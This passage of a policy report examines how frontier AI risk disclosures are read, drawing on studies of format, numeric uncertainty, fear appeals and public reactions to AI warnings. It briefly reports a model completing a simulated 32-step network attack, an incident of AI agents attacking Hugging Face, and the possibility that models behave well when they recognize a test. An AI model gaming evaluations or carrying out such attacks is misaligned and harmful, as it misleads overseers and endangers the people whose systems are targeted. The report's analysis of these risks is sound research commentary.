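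Ben-Shahar and Schneider are closer to this position than their conclusion suggests. They say that people facing hard decisions want advice more than data, and they recommend sources such as *Consumer Reports* and the ratings that campaign groups give to senators. But advisers need data too. *Consumer Reports* can buy and test a toaster, but an outside expert can't buy an unreleased model or the records of a developer's internal tests. Independent advice about frontier AI may therefore depend on a disclosure law.

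Ben-Shahar and Schneider, in *Response to Disclosurites* (The Regulatory Review, 2015), dismiss their critics' arguments as "peripheral defenses" of a method that fails at its main task. That may be right for mortgages, where disclosures go directly to the borrower. The objection is weaker for frontier AI laws, because Bommasani and colleagues recommended public disclosure partly for journalists and academics. The legal scholar Richard Craswell also points out that a disclosure can push sellers to improve their products even if it doesn't help anyone choose between the existing ones.

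A more serious problem is that it is hard to guarantee advice will be expert and serve the person who receives it, as Ben-Shahar and Schneider admit. Few journalists can evaluate a test of an AI model's biological-weapons capabilities. Campaigners can hire experts but have a cause to promote, and many of the best-qualified researchers work for the developers or depend on them for access to models.

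Specialists and the public need different documents. Specialists need the number of attempts, the error rates and the instructions the testers gave the model, while most other readers need a short account of what the results mean. A single document written for both is likely to be too long for the public and too vague for specialists.

### Three gaps in AI transparency laws

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines laws that require developers to describe their training data, mainly the EU's AI Act and California's AB 2013. It identifies three fallacies in these laws, which are gaps that lawmakers tend to overlook. These fallacies apply to risk disclosure to different degrees.

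The "specification gap" is the difference between what a law is supposed to achieve and what it requires companies to publish. For example, people may want to know whether a developer trained a model on their personal data. To find out, they would need some way to query the training set, but AB 2013 only requires the developer to state whether the data includes personal information. SB 53 has the same problem. Readers of a transparency report want to know how dangerous a model is, but the law requires only a summary of test results, not the error rates needed to interpret them.

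The "enforcement gap" is the difference between what a law requires and what anyone checks. Shen and colleagues point out that nutrition labels, which many people want AI documentation to resemble, are poorly policed. In 1994, the US Food and Drug Administration sampled products at random and found that 48% misrepresented their vitamin A and C content. Between 1998 and 2008, it obtained only two court injunctions against misleading labels. California's AB 2013 doesn't name an agency to enforce it, and the state would probably have to use its general consumer law, which carries penalties of up to $2,500 per violation.

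Risk disclosure is in a somewhat better position. SB 53 has its own, much larger penalty and bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Claims about risk are also easier to check in principle. Shen and colleagues explain that outsiders can hardly ever establish from a finished model what data went into it, whereas an evaluator with access to a model can repeat a test of its capabilities. But developers often run the most important tests with safeguards switched off, and the public gets the version with safeguards on. An outsider who can't reproduce a dangerous result doesn't know whether the developer exaggerated or the safeguards worked.

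The "impact gap" is the difference between publishing information and changing anything. Shen and colleagues say that to close it, consumers have to understand the information, have an alternative to switch to, and pressure companies into making the intended improvement. Risk disclosure depends on understanding as much as data disclosure does, but it mostly doesn't depend on alternatives, because people can't escape these dangers by switching products.

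Pressure to disclose can also lead companies to disclose too much. After US law required food labels to declare sesame, more products listed it as an ingredient, because companies were less likely to be penalized for declaring too much than too little. The same incentive probably lengthened the list of risk factors in Anthropic's share prospectus.

Shen and colleagues conclude that complete disclosures would overwhelm ordinary consumers and that laws should be designed for the journalists, academics and nonprofits who can explain the disclosures to the public. This is probably right, but their paper analyzes laws and earlier research, and doesn't test whether readers learn more from an explanation than from the original disclosure.

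### Short summaries and full reports

The most useful experiment would give some people a transparency report published under California's SB 53, give others a summary or nothing, and compare each group's beliefs with what the test results warrant. No one appears to have published such an experiment for SB 53 or any other frontier AI law. The laws are new, but developers had voluntarily published system cards for years, so researchers could have started earlier. The available evidence comes from less dangerous AI systems and from other fields.

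The closest study, *Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025), is about the length and layout of AI documents. The researchers designed a one-page card that describes an AI system's purpose, data, benefits, risks and safeguards in plain language, and compared it with a conventional report on the same subjects. The 235 participants were 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the public who matched the US population by age, sex and race. Each used the card for one of two imaginary supermarket systems and the report for the other. One system recognized customers' faces at the checkout, and the other read number plates in the car park.

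After reading each document, participants wrote an email recommending or opposing the system. Two of the researchers scored the emails from 1 to 5 without knowing which document the writer had used. Emails based on the card averaged 3.33, and those based on the report averaged 2.12.

| Readers | Email score with report | Email score with card | Time with report | Time with card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
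| AI developers | 2.17 | 3.53 | 7 min 40 s | 6 min 5 s |
| Compliance experts | 2.31 | 3.59 | 9 min 55 s | 7 min 24 s |
| Members of the public | 1.91 | 2.92 | 6 min 34 s | 5 min 26 s |

Members of the public wrote better emails with the card than compliance experts did with the report. This suggests that a poor format can hinder a reader more than a lack of expertise does, and that experts would also benefit from a good summary.

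The scoring probably favoured the card. The researchers gave high marks to emails that made specific arguments about risks, data, benefits and safeguards, and the card set out these subjects under separate headings. A participant could do well by picking one point from under each heading. The scores therefore show that people could find and use information quickly, but not whether they judged the size of a risk correctly. The risks were also familiar, such as the misuse of personal data. Readers of a card about biological weapons would have much less experience to draw on.

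Some participants worried that the card left out too much. In an earlier experiment cited by Bogucka and colleagues, Bracamonte and colleagues showed non-experts long and short descriptions of AI models. Readers found the short descriptions easier to understand, but these made them trust the AI slightly less. A short summary with a link to the full document might avoid this, although few people would follow the link.

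In *Using a Drug Facts Box to Communicate Drug Benefits and Harms* (2009), Lisa Schwartz, Steven Woloshin and Gilbert Welch tested whether people correctly understood facts about drugs' benefits and harms. They ran two randomized trials, with 231 and 219 US adults, in which participants read real advertisements for two drugs. The control group saw the ads with their usual page of small print. The other participants saw a "drug facts box" in place of the small print. This table showed how often good and bad outcomes occurred with and without the drug.

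In one trial, people were asked which of two heartburn drugs they would take if both were free. One drug was clearly more effective, and 68% of the people who saw the boxes chose it, compared with 31% of the control group. The other trial included a statin, a drug that lowers the risk of heart disease. Of the people who saw the box, 72% correctly quantified the statin's benefit, compared with 9% of the control group. In the control group, 65% overestimated the benefit at least tenfold.

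These very large effects are hard to reconcile with the claim that disclosure can't be fixed. But they depend on having good numbers to put in the box, which clinical trials had provided. The closest equivalent for AI is an "uplift" study, in which some people attempt a task with a model's help and others with only the internet. A developer could present the results in the same two columns. The table would show how much the model helped with a laboratory exercise, but no records exist for calculating the rate of catastrophic attacks with and without it.

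### Words, numbers and pictures

System cards often describe danger in words rather than numbers, and readers may disagree widely about the meaning of phrases such as Anthropic's "substantial probability" or OpenAI's "on the cusp".

Climate scientists have tried to solve the same problem with fixed definitions. In the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), "very likely" means a probability above 90% and "very unlikely" means below 10%. *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009), by David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por, describes a study in which 223 volunteers read sentences from IPCC reports and estimated the probability each one conveyed. Their estimates were too close to 50%, even among those who could look up the official definitions, and varied with their views on climate change.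 Volunteers did better when the sentences gave the numbers alongside the words.

Budescu and colleagues found the same pattern across 24 countries and 17 languages in *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements around the World* (2014). This is good evidence that verbal probabilities mislead people, and it probably applies to AI, since people misread the words for reasons that have little to do with climate. Readers are likely to underestimate a danger that a developer calls "very likely" and overestimate one it calls "very unlikely".

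Adding numbers to verbal terms might not work as well for catastrophic AI risks, for two reasons. The IPCC's terms have official meanings, so researchers could tell when readers misinterpreted them, whereas "on the cusp" has no agreed numerical value. AI risks may also have very small probabilities. "Very unlikely (below 10%)" covers both one in twenty and one in a million, which call for very different responses. Developers often have no good basis for choosing between them, so giving a more precise number could make a guess look like a measurement.

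Pictures are easier to notice than numbers, but they tend to push everyone's beliefs in the same direction. Bubb discusses an experiment in which people saw written warnings about smoking, either alone or with one of several disturbing images. Five of the images raised people's estimates of a smoker's chance of getting at least one of the diseases in question. This would be an improvement if smokers generally underestimated the danger.

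Bubb checked this against a survey that asked smokers how many out of 100 smokers would die of a smoking-related illness. The correct answer was about 50. Only 41.5% gave a lower number, and the other 58.5% were already accurate or too pessimistic. An image that raised everybody's estimate would therefore make more smokers' estimates worse than better. An accurate figure could in principle correct both overestimates and underestimates. The same reasoning applies to a dramatic account of an AI disaster, except that nobody knows what proportion of the public underestimates the danger.

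Images may still change what people do, partly through fear, but a change in behaviour isn't proof of understanding. When Starbucks cafés posted calorie counts, average calories per purchase fell by 6%. Customers didn't know the products' calorie content any better, although more of them mentioned calories or health as a reason for their choice. The notices probably reminded them of something they already cared about.

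### Uncertainty, detail and trust

Developers might worry that readers will stop trusting them if they admit how little they know. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested this worry in *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (2020), using five experiments, including one on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in total. Participants read figures on subjects such as unemployment, migration and global warming. Some saw only the figure, while others also saw a numerical range or a verbal statement that the figure was uncertain.

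People noticed when a figure was presented as uncertain, but their trust in the figure and its source fell only slightly. Verbal statements of uncertainty caused most of the drop, while numerical ranges caused little. So a developer that tests a model ten times can probably report the range of results without losing much credibility.

How readers would respond to uncertainty about catastrophe is less clear. Most of the facts in these experiments could be counted or measured, such as the number of people out of work. AI experts disagree about whether some disasters are even possible, and readers might find a range from almost zero to almost certain useless. The disclosure would also come from a company that profits from the model, and readers could take its uncertainty as an excuse.

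More detail can also reduce trust. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026) studied how 40 people reacted to notices that a news article had been written or edited with AI. Over three sessions, participants read short articles on politics and lifestyle with no notice, a one-line notice or a detailed one. They rated how fair, unbiased and accurate each article was and chose whether to spend a token to see its source. At the end of each session, they decided whether they would subscribe to the outlet.

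Trust ratings and subscriptions fell only with the detailed notices; with one-line notices, they were about the same as with no notice. Participants checked sources more often with either kind of notice than with none, and most often with the detailed kind. Yet about two-thirds of participants said they preferred detailed notices, and most of the rest wanted more detail to be available on request.

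Length may not have caused the effect. For a lightly edited article, the short notice mentioned only an extra layer of editing, while the long one said that AI had helped with structure, language and suggestions for fact-checking. Readers of the long notice could reasonably conclude that AI had done more. The sample was also small, and an AI-assisted article about politics is very different from a model that might help someone attack a power grid.

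Even so, readers were right to trust the article less and check its source if the detailed notice revealed a good reason for caution. A developer that honestly reported a serious danger could lose trust even though it had informed its readers, while a reassuring but empty summary could gain trust by misleading them. Researchers can therefore use trust to measure a disclosure's quality only when they know how much trust the discloser deserves.

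### Reporting three successes in ten

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported in 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network in 3 of 10 attempts. The network had no active defenders. A disclosure could present this result in at least four ways.

| Wording | What a reader is likely to infer | What the reader still can't tell |
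|---|---|---|
| "The model can take over a corporate network." | It succeeds whenever somebody asks, including on real networks. | How often it succeeded, and against what |
| "The model succeeded 30% of the time." | The institute has measured the rate precisely. | How many attempts there were |
| "The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts." | It succeeds sometimes, in a small test. | How much luck could have affected the result |
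| "The model completed a simulated 32-step attack, on a network without active defenders, in 3 of 10 attempts. Its success rate in this test could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%." | It has the ability, but nobody knows its success rate with any precision. | How it would do against defenders, and whether anyone will use it this way |

These inferences are informed guesses, since nobody seems to have tested the four versions on readers. But in a related study, *"A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow"* (2005), Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues asked people in five cities what a forecast of a 30% chance of rain meant. It means that it rains on 30% of the days with such a forecast, but many people thought it would rain for 30% of the day or over 30% of the region. A reader of a disclosure could similarly take "30%" to mean that 30% of corporate networks are vulnerable, or that there is a 30% chance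 of an attack.

Writing "3 of 10 attempts" makes these mistakes less likely because it specifies what the figure is a proportion of. Bogucka and colleagues also cite research showing that people who are less comfortable with numbers understand "3 out of 10" better than "30%". The frequency also shows how small the test was, but most readers won't know how much that matters.

The range in the fourth version is a 95% confidence interval, which assumes that the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed. Its lower end is the success rate at which 3 or more successes in 10 attempts would happen only 2.5% of the time. Its upper end is the rate at which 3 or fewer would happen only 2.5% of the time:

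P(3 or more successes, if the rate is 6.7%) ≈ 2.5%

P(3 or fewer successes, if the rate is 65.2%) ≈ 2.5%

If a model succeeds in 30 of 100 attempts at a task, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate is about 21% to 40%. With far fewer attempts, the same 30% result would have a much wider interval. A reader who sees only "30%" can't tell a rough estimate from a much better one.

The rate for a single attempt may also be the wrong figure for somebody who runs a network, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt is independent and has a probability *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in five attempts is

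1 − (1 − *p*)^5

An attacker who makes five independent attempts has about a 30% chance of succeeding at least once if the success rate per attempt, *p*, is 7%, 83% if *p* is 30% and more than 99% if *p* is 65%. Even a 7% success rate is therefore not harmless. But a real defender might notice the first failed attempt and block the rest. The confidence interval of 7% to 65% only covers the luck involved in running the same test ten times, so the success rate on a well-defended network could be below 7%.

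The fourth version is the most informative, and experiments by van der Bles and colleagues suggest that including the range would reduce trust in the institute only slightly. It is also the longest and the easiest to quote selectively. Someone who wanted a frightening figure could report a success rate "as high as 65%" and leave out the 7% and the absence of defenders.

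## When risk information causes alarm

A reader can understand that a model succeeded in 3 of 10 simulated attacks and still be too frightened by it, or not frightened enough. *Risk as Feelings* (Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues, 2001) observed that nearly all theories of choice assumed people weigh how likely an outcome is against how bad it would be, and proposed that feelings at the moment of decision also influence the choice independently. Someone can believe that flying is safe and still be terrified on the plane, and the paper argued that when feelings and beliefs conflict like this, feelings often determine what people do.

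### How feeling enters a judgment of risk

Some dangers frighten people much more than their death tolls would predict. *Perception of Risk* (1987), by the psychologist Paul Slovic, summarizes years of surveys in which he and his colleagues asked people to rate dozens of hazards on characteristics such as how new, voluntary or controllable they were. Two factors, "dread" and "unknown" risk, explained most of the differences in the ratings. People feel dread about a hazard that seems uncontrollable, deadly, potentially catastrophic and unfair in whom it harms. A hazard is "unknown" if it is new, hard to observe, slow to take effect and poorly understood by science.

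The more people dreaded something, the riskier they tended to think it was. Members of the League of Women Voters and a group of college students both ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies. Experts, whose rankings closely followed annual deaths, put it 20th.

Slovic also noticed that a small accident can cause a large reaction if people take it as a signal of worse to come. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant killed nobody at the time, but it badly damaged the industry. Slovic's surveys long predate frontier AI, but a biological attack planned with a model's help would presumably score high on both dread and the unknown. A developer that discloses such a risk should expect a strong reaction even if it reports a small probability.

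People also use their general feeling about a technology to answer specific questions about it, a shortcut that psychologists call the affect heuristic. For example, they tend to think that a technology with large benefits has small risks, even though risky technologies often have large benefits because nobody would accept them otherwise. In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (2000), Melissa Finucane and colleagues found that this tendency grew stronger when participants had to answer quickly.

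In a second experiment, participants read about nuclear power, natural gas or food preservatives. Those who read only that the benefits were high tended to rate the risks lower afterwards, although they had read nothing about risk. Similarly, those who read only about risks tended to change their ratings of the benefits. Not everyone's ratings shifted this way, but enough did to suggest that the text changed how people felt about the technology, and that this feeling then affected their other judgments about it.

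Someone who reads in a system card that a model helps with drug research could easily be impressed and conclude that the model is safe, although the same knowledge of biology could help somebody make a weapon.

Strong feelings can also make people insensitive to probability, as Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee argued in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001). They asked students how much they would pay to avoid a hypothetical risk of either a $20 penalty or a short, painful but harmless electric shock. The median student would pay $1 to avoid a 1% chance of the penalty and $18 to avoid a 99% chance. For the shock, the medians were $7 and $10.

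The risk of a shock had become 99 times greater, but the price students would pay to avoid it rose by less than half. They reacted strongly to the possibility of a shock and gave little weight to its probability, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls probability neglect. The students only imagined the shock, and hypothetical prices are often unreliable. If the effect is real, though, it affects how people use the probabilities that a good disclosure provides. The difference between a 1% and a 30% chance that a model is dangerous should matter a great deal to a legislator, who may barely notice it if the danger is a pandemic.

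A disclosure can cause anger as well as fear. For *Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism* (2003), Jennifer Lerner and colleagues ran an experiment with 973 Americans two months after the September 11 attacks. Some participants wrote about what made them afraid of terrorism and saw a frightening news item. Others wrote about what made them angry and saw a news item chosen to make them angrier. The fear group gave higher estimates of future risks than the anger group.

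Lerner's explanation is that people feel afraid when they are uncertain and lack control, and angry when they are sure who is to blame. Anger also increased support for deporting foreigners without valid visas, while fear increased support for building ties with Muslim countries.

People will probably feel fear when a developer admits it can't rule out a danger, and anger when they learn it concealed one. Lerner's results suggest that concealment could lead people to demand punishment while thinking the danger itself is smaller. Pollsters couldn't tell fear from anger if they asked only how "concerned" people are.

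### Fear and what people can do about it

Fear makes some people act on a warning and others avoid it. In 1992, the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model to explain why. In Witte's model, people who read a warning first judge how serious the harm is and how likely it is to affect them. They pay no further attention if the threat seems small, but if it seems large, they become afraid and consider whether the recommended action would work and whether they can take it.

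People who think they can deal with the danger try to do so, which Witte calls danger control. Everyone else turns to fear control, managing their fear by avoiding the subject, denying the risk or deciding that the warning is manipulative. In this account, efficacy information determines which of the two responses a frightened reader has.

Witte's model suits medical warnings better than frontier AI frameworks, because a framework may show that a danger is manageable without giving readers anything to do about it. *Fear and Collective Efficacy Under Abstract Risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies the model to lawmakers. It predicts that lawmakers who think AI is very dangerous but doubt regulation would work will delay or make speeches. The essay has no data on lawmakers, but it points out that Congress regulated nuclear power without understanding reactor physics, because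 the danger was obvious and licensing seemed workable.

The best evidence on Witte's claim comes from *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), a meta-analysis that statistically combined the results from 248 samples, with 27,372 people in total. In each study, researchers showed some participants a more frightening message than others and measured whether they moved towards the attitude or behaviour it recommended. The average effect was 0.29 standard deviations, which means that a typical person who saw the more frightening message was more persuaded than about 61% of the comparison group.

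| Message | Average effect (standard deviations) | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| Includes efficacy information | 0.43 | 92 |
| Has no efficacy information | 0.21 | 154 |
| Stresses both severity and personal risk | 0.39 | 78 |
| Stresses severity only | 0.23 | 125 |
| Recommends a one-time action | 0.43 | 82 |
| Recommends a repeated action | 0.21 | 166 |
| Depicts high rather than moderate fear | −0.05 | 21 |

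Frightening messages that also told people what to do were about twice as effective as those that didn't, as Witte's model implies. But the messages without instructions still persuaded people a little on average, which contradicts the stronger claim that they backfire.

The results varied far more than chance would explain, so the average can hide failures. Tannenbaum and colleagues included an antismoking experiment by Norman Wong and Joseph Cappella in which frightening messages raised smokers' intention to quit by 0.81 standard deviations when paired with strong efficacy information, but had no effect when paired with weak efficacy information. Comparisons across the whole collection are less reliable than this experiment, because the studies that offered efficacy information may have differed from the others in other ways.

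The table also shows that raising fear from moderate to high did not make messages more persuasive, so a developer or campaigner who has made a danger clear won't persuade readers more by making it sound worse. Messages that stressed only severity changed attitudes and intentions but had no clear effect on behaviour. Most warnings about catastrophic AI risk are of this kind, because they describe an enormous harm but can't show that any reader is more at risk than anyone else.

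Most of the studies show that frightening messages persuade, but not that fear is the reason, because only 71 of the 248 samples included a measure of how afraid people were. Effects on behaviour are even less certain. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found only one that measured whether people got vaccinated. In that study, adding a frightening element to an information flipchart made no difference. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior*, a meta-analysis of road safety messages, quotes two psychologists who think emotion's direct effects are "more mental than behavioral".

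Researchers have argued for decades about whether frightening messages work. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* reports that some still think such messages work only in very rare cases, and that American public health bodies disagree about whether to use them. Even if Tannenbaum and colleagues are right, they measured whether people did what the message recommended. An exaggerated warning could do very well on that measure and still leave its readers badly misinformed.

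### Experiments on AI warnings

Researchers have tested news stories, a public lecture and campaign messages about AI risk, but apparently not the documents that the new laws require. They found that warnings can change what people believe about AI, at least for a few minutes.

Some critics accept that warnings about human extinction change beliefs, but argue that attention to a speculative catastrophe distracts people from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw five headlines with short introductions about existential risks, immediate harms or benefits of AI, while a control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the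 *New York Times* so that only their content would differ.

Headlines about existential risk led people to rate AI as more capable of causing an existential catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Concern about immediate harms did not fall consistently. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk expected immediate harms to have less impact, by 0.42 points out of 10, but the effect narrowly missed significance after a correction for the number of hypotheses. It did not appear in the third and largest experiment, where every group thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

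This is fairly strong evidence against the simplest version of the distraction argument, in which a person who worries more about extinction worries less about bias. Hoes and Gilardi did not test whether the two topics compete for newspaper space or a legislative committee's time, where distraction seems more likely.

Longer texts appear to have larger effects. In a US experiment published in Science Communication in 2025, some participants read a mock news article of about 400 words on either the benefits or the risks of AI for jobs, health care, public safety and education. A control group read only a short definition of AI. On a seven-point scale, the article about risks made people's view of AI's effects 0.80 points more negative. It increased their support for federal regulation by only 0.21 points. The article about benefits made people's view of the effects 0.40 points more positive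 and did not significantly change their support for regulation.

People who read the warning also had slightly less faith in science to solve problems in general. But the researchers measured responses straight after the reading, when effects tend to be largest. They also excluded anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on the article. They couldn't apply this rule to the control group, which had no article, so the groups may have differed in patience or interest.

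At a public event at Harvard in March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, then discussed it with a moderator who raised counterarguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that the median estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%.

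The median exaggerates the change because participants chose from seven ranges, so it could only jump from the middle of one range (40–60%) to the middle of the next (60–80%). The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people who answered both surveys, 54 gave the same answer twice, 29 gave a higher answer the second time and 6 gave a lower one. The effect depended on how much people already knew. Among the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine gave a higher answer and none gave a lower one, while among the ten self-described experts, none gave a higher answer and two gave a lower one.

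The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and about half of the 180 people there did not complete both surveys. Participants may also have felt expected to give a higher number. The study had no control group, and the speaker helped write it. Kestin and Soares acknowledge most of these problems. The event plausibly persuaded some newcomers, but the results can't show whether it made their estimates more accurate. The AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%, but the Harvard survey asked people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely without outside interference, which should produce higher answers.

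Campaigners are more interested in what makes people act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans about 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each respondent saw 15 random sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall, behind those about weapons of mass destruction, inequality and mental health.

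This method ranks messages well because respondents can't call all of them compelling. But a ranking can't show whether any message changed a belief or got anyone to sign a petition. People might have favored the most popular message only because it repeated what they already thought, and even the least popular one might have worked. Each theme also had only three messages, and a single badly received one pulled down the average for mental health. Several of the researchers work for organizations that campaign on AI or advise on policy. They had argued in advance that talk of extinction puts people off, although that doesn't make the ranking wrong.

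One of their explanations is that people defend themselves against reminders of death. Tannenbaum and colleagues had tested several predictions of this theory, and the data supported none of them. The prediction that came closest was that messages mentioning death would do worse when they asked people to give up something that boosted their self-esteem, such as tanning, but the difference was not significant and depended on only 24 samples. A simpler explanation may be that people find extinction by AI implausible.

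Focus groups run by Engagious, an American research firm, produced similar evidence. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes sessions in July and August in which conservative and liberal men and women turned a dial to record their reactions as they listened to a script. In July, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found these fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, the script described the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Most participants had never heard of the incident, and many were horrified. They now found catastrophic risk much more plausible.

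Engagious gives no sample size or scores, and it changed other parts of the script between the two rounds. For example, the new version also admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction, which could have made sceptics more receptive. The result is still plausible, and if a real incident does persuade people more than an executive's warning, the incident reports that California keeps confidential may inform the public better than the frameworks it publishes. But a single dramatic incident can also mislead, because it is a poor guide to how often such incidents happen.

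None of these experiments measured belief, emotion and policy support together and reported all three.

| Study | Belief about risk | Emotion | Support for policy or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi | AI seemed more capable of causing catastrophe | No result in the main article | No result in the main article |
| Mock news articles | Much more negative after the article on risks | Not measured | Slightly more support for regulation |
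| Kestin and Soares | Mean estimate up 6 points | Not measured | Agreement that the risk should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96% |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | Not measured | Not measured | Existential risk ranked last as a reason to act |
| Engagious | Catastrophe seemed more plausible after a real incident | Many participants horrified | Support for regulation did not depend on worry about catastrophe |

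Belief in the risks and support for policy seem only loosely connected. In the first round of Engagious's focus groups, people supported all six proposed policies, including government testing and a mandatory "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. If most people favour safety rules anyway, frightening them more can't add much support. Doubt that the rules would work may be a bigger obstacle. One liberal participant asked who was regulating the regulators, a doubt similar to the one Witte thought would turn fear into avoidance.

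### Whether fear belongs in policy

Sunstein's *Laws of Fear* (2005) makes the best-known case for protecting policy from public alarm. He argues that people who neglect probability will demand expensive protection from vivid dangers while ignoring ordinary ones that kill more people. Precautions also create risks. After September 11, many Americans drove instead of flying, and Gerd Gigerenzer later estimated that this caused about 1,500 additional road deaths in the following year.

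Sunstein wants governments to respect people's values but not their factual mistakes. He would therefore give a large role to expert agencies that compare costs and benefits and are somewhat insulated from public pressure. Such an agency could read a worrying system card, consider the error rates and decide that no emergency measure was necessary, even if voters demanded one.

The legal scholar Dan Kahan objects in *Two Conceptions of Emotion in Risk Regulation* (2008) that this treats fear as a malfunction. In his view, emotions express what people value, and people with different values fear different things. An expert who sets public fear aside and counts only expected deaths is also making a value judgment, namely that only deaths count. The philosopher Sabine Roeser goes further in *Risk, Technology, and Moral Emotions* (2018), arguing that emotions such as sympathy and indignation help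 people notice morally important things that a probability leaves out, such as whether the people at risk consented and whether someone else gets the benefits.

Slovic's surveys give them some support. The people who ranked nuclear power as the most dangerous technology were worried about a disaster, which annual death figures could not rule out, even though they did not think nuclear power killed many people in a normal year. They also cared about control and fairness, which is reasonable.

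But an emotion can be right about what matters and still mislead people about how likely a harm is. Indignation at a company that exposes strangers to a danger without their consent is a sensible response to the unfairness, but it doesn't help anyone judge whether the chance of an attack is 1% or 30%. Kahan and Roeser are most convincing on whether a risk is acceptable, and Sunstein on how large it is. Frontier AI also creates a practical problem for Sunstein. So many of its experts depend on AI companies that insulating them from voters could leave them more exposed to industry influence.

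Great concern about an unlikely event is not necessarily a mistake either. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* complained about "fearmongering" over existential risks from AI. *Big bang, low bar* replies that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a million deaths has the same expected death toll as an accident certain to kill a thousand. Someone very worried about the first may be weighing its probability correctly. They are neglecting probability only if they would be just as worried if the chance were one in a million.

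### Warranted and unwarranted alarm

How worried people are at any one time is a poor measure of whether they have understood the evidence. A better measure is whether their concern rises after worrying results and falls after reassuring ones.

The invented example from the start of this report can show how far it should fall. With the error rates given there, a positive result is 8 times as likely from a dangerous model as from a harmless one (0.80 / 0.10), and a negative result is only 2/9 as likely (0.20 / 0.90). Suppose a model fails its first test and passes two more, and that the results are independent. The initial chance of 5% is the same as odds of 1 to 19, so the odds that the model is dangerous become

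(1/19) × 8 × (2/9) × (2/9) ≈ 0.021

A well-calibrated reader would go from 5% to 30% after the first test, about 9% after the second and about 2% after the third, ending up less worried than at the start. A reader who responds only to bad news would stay at 30%, and each new alarm would push their estimate higher, even if every disclosure was accurate.

There is some evidence that people react more strongly to bad news than to good news. In *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy* (1993), Slovic asked 103 students how 45 imaginary news events would affect their trust in the managers of a nearby nuclear plant. Bad news reduced their trust much more than good news increased it. In the experiment with mock articles about AI, the warning changed people's beliefs roughly twice as much as the favourable article did. Neither result proves that people were irrational, because the bad news may have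 been stronger evidence than the good news.

Readers can also have good reasons to discount reassurance. If models behave well when they recognize a test, so that the test catches only 40% of the dangerous ones, the same three results should leave the estimate at about 9% instead of 2%. Companies also have a motive to say their products are safe. An admission of danger is usually more believable because it goes against the company's interest, though less so if the warning also attracts customers or investors.

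A fair experiment would need to remove these reasons. Researchers could use results from an independent institute, state the test's error rates, and randomly assign people to read a worrying or a reassuring report. They would ask people for a probability estimate before and after reading, and compare the change with what the error rates justify. They should also measure fear and anger separately from the estimate, since people might correctly lower their estimate and still feel afraid. No published study of frontier AI seems to have done this.

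Such an experiment might find that people barely distinguish between AI systems. Lima, Gil Gasiola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Citizens Agree with the EU AI Act?*, asked 1,421 people in Germany, Spain, France and the United States about 48 systems, some of which the EU bans and some of which it hardly regulates. Participants considered all of them moderately risky and wanted them all regulated, but mostly opposed bans. Systems this different are unlikely to be about equally dangerous, even if participants may have had good reasons to reject the EU's categories. Lima and colleagues suggest that people may not be able to tell the levels of risk apart. Readers who are moderately worried about every system could stay just as worried about a particular model after learning whether it had passed its tests.

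## When risk disclosures are taken for advertising

When a company calls its own model dangerous, readers may wonder why it is telling them. They may conclude that the model must be very powerful, which feeds hype, or that the company must gain something from the warning, which feeds distrust. Either conclusion could be correct, and the same reader can believe both, but neither has much to do with how likely the harm is.

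A warning that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon is evidence of ability, because the model would need to know a good deal of biology to do so. The warning feeds hype when readers conclude, without further evidence, that the model can also run a business or outwit its operators. It's hard to predict how overestimating the model's power will affect readers' estimates of its risk. They may decide that such a powerful system must be dangerous in other ways too, or, through the affect heuristic, they may be so impressed that the risks seem smaller.

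Distrust is a sensible response to a source with something to sell, but it should make a warning less informative, not turn it into evidence of safety. In the invented example used earlier, 5% of models are dangerous, and a test flags 80% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the others. Now suppose the company reports the result itself, and there is a probability *m* that it would announce a danger whatever the test showed, for the publicity. Its warning then multiplies the odds that the model is dangerous by

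(0.80(1 − *m*) + *m*) / (0.10(1 − *m*) + *m*)

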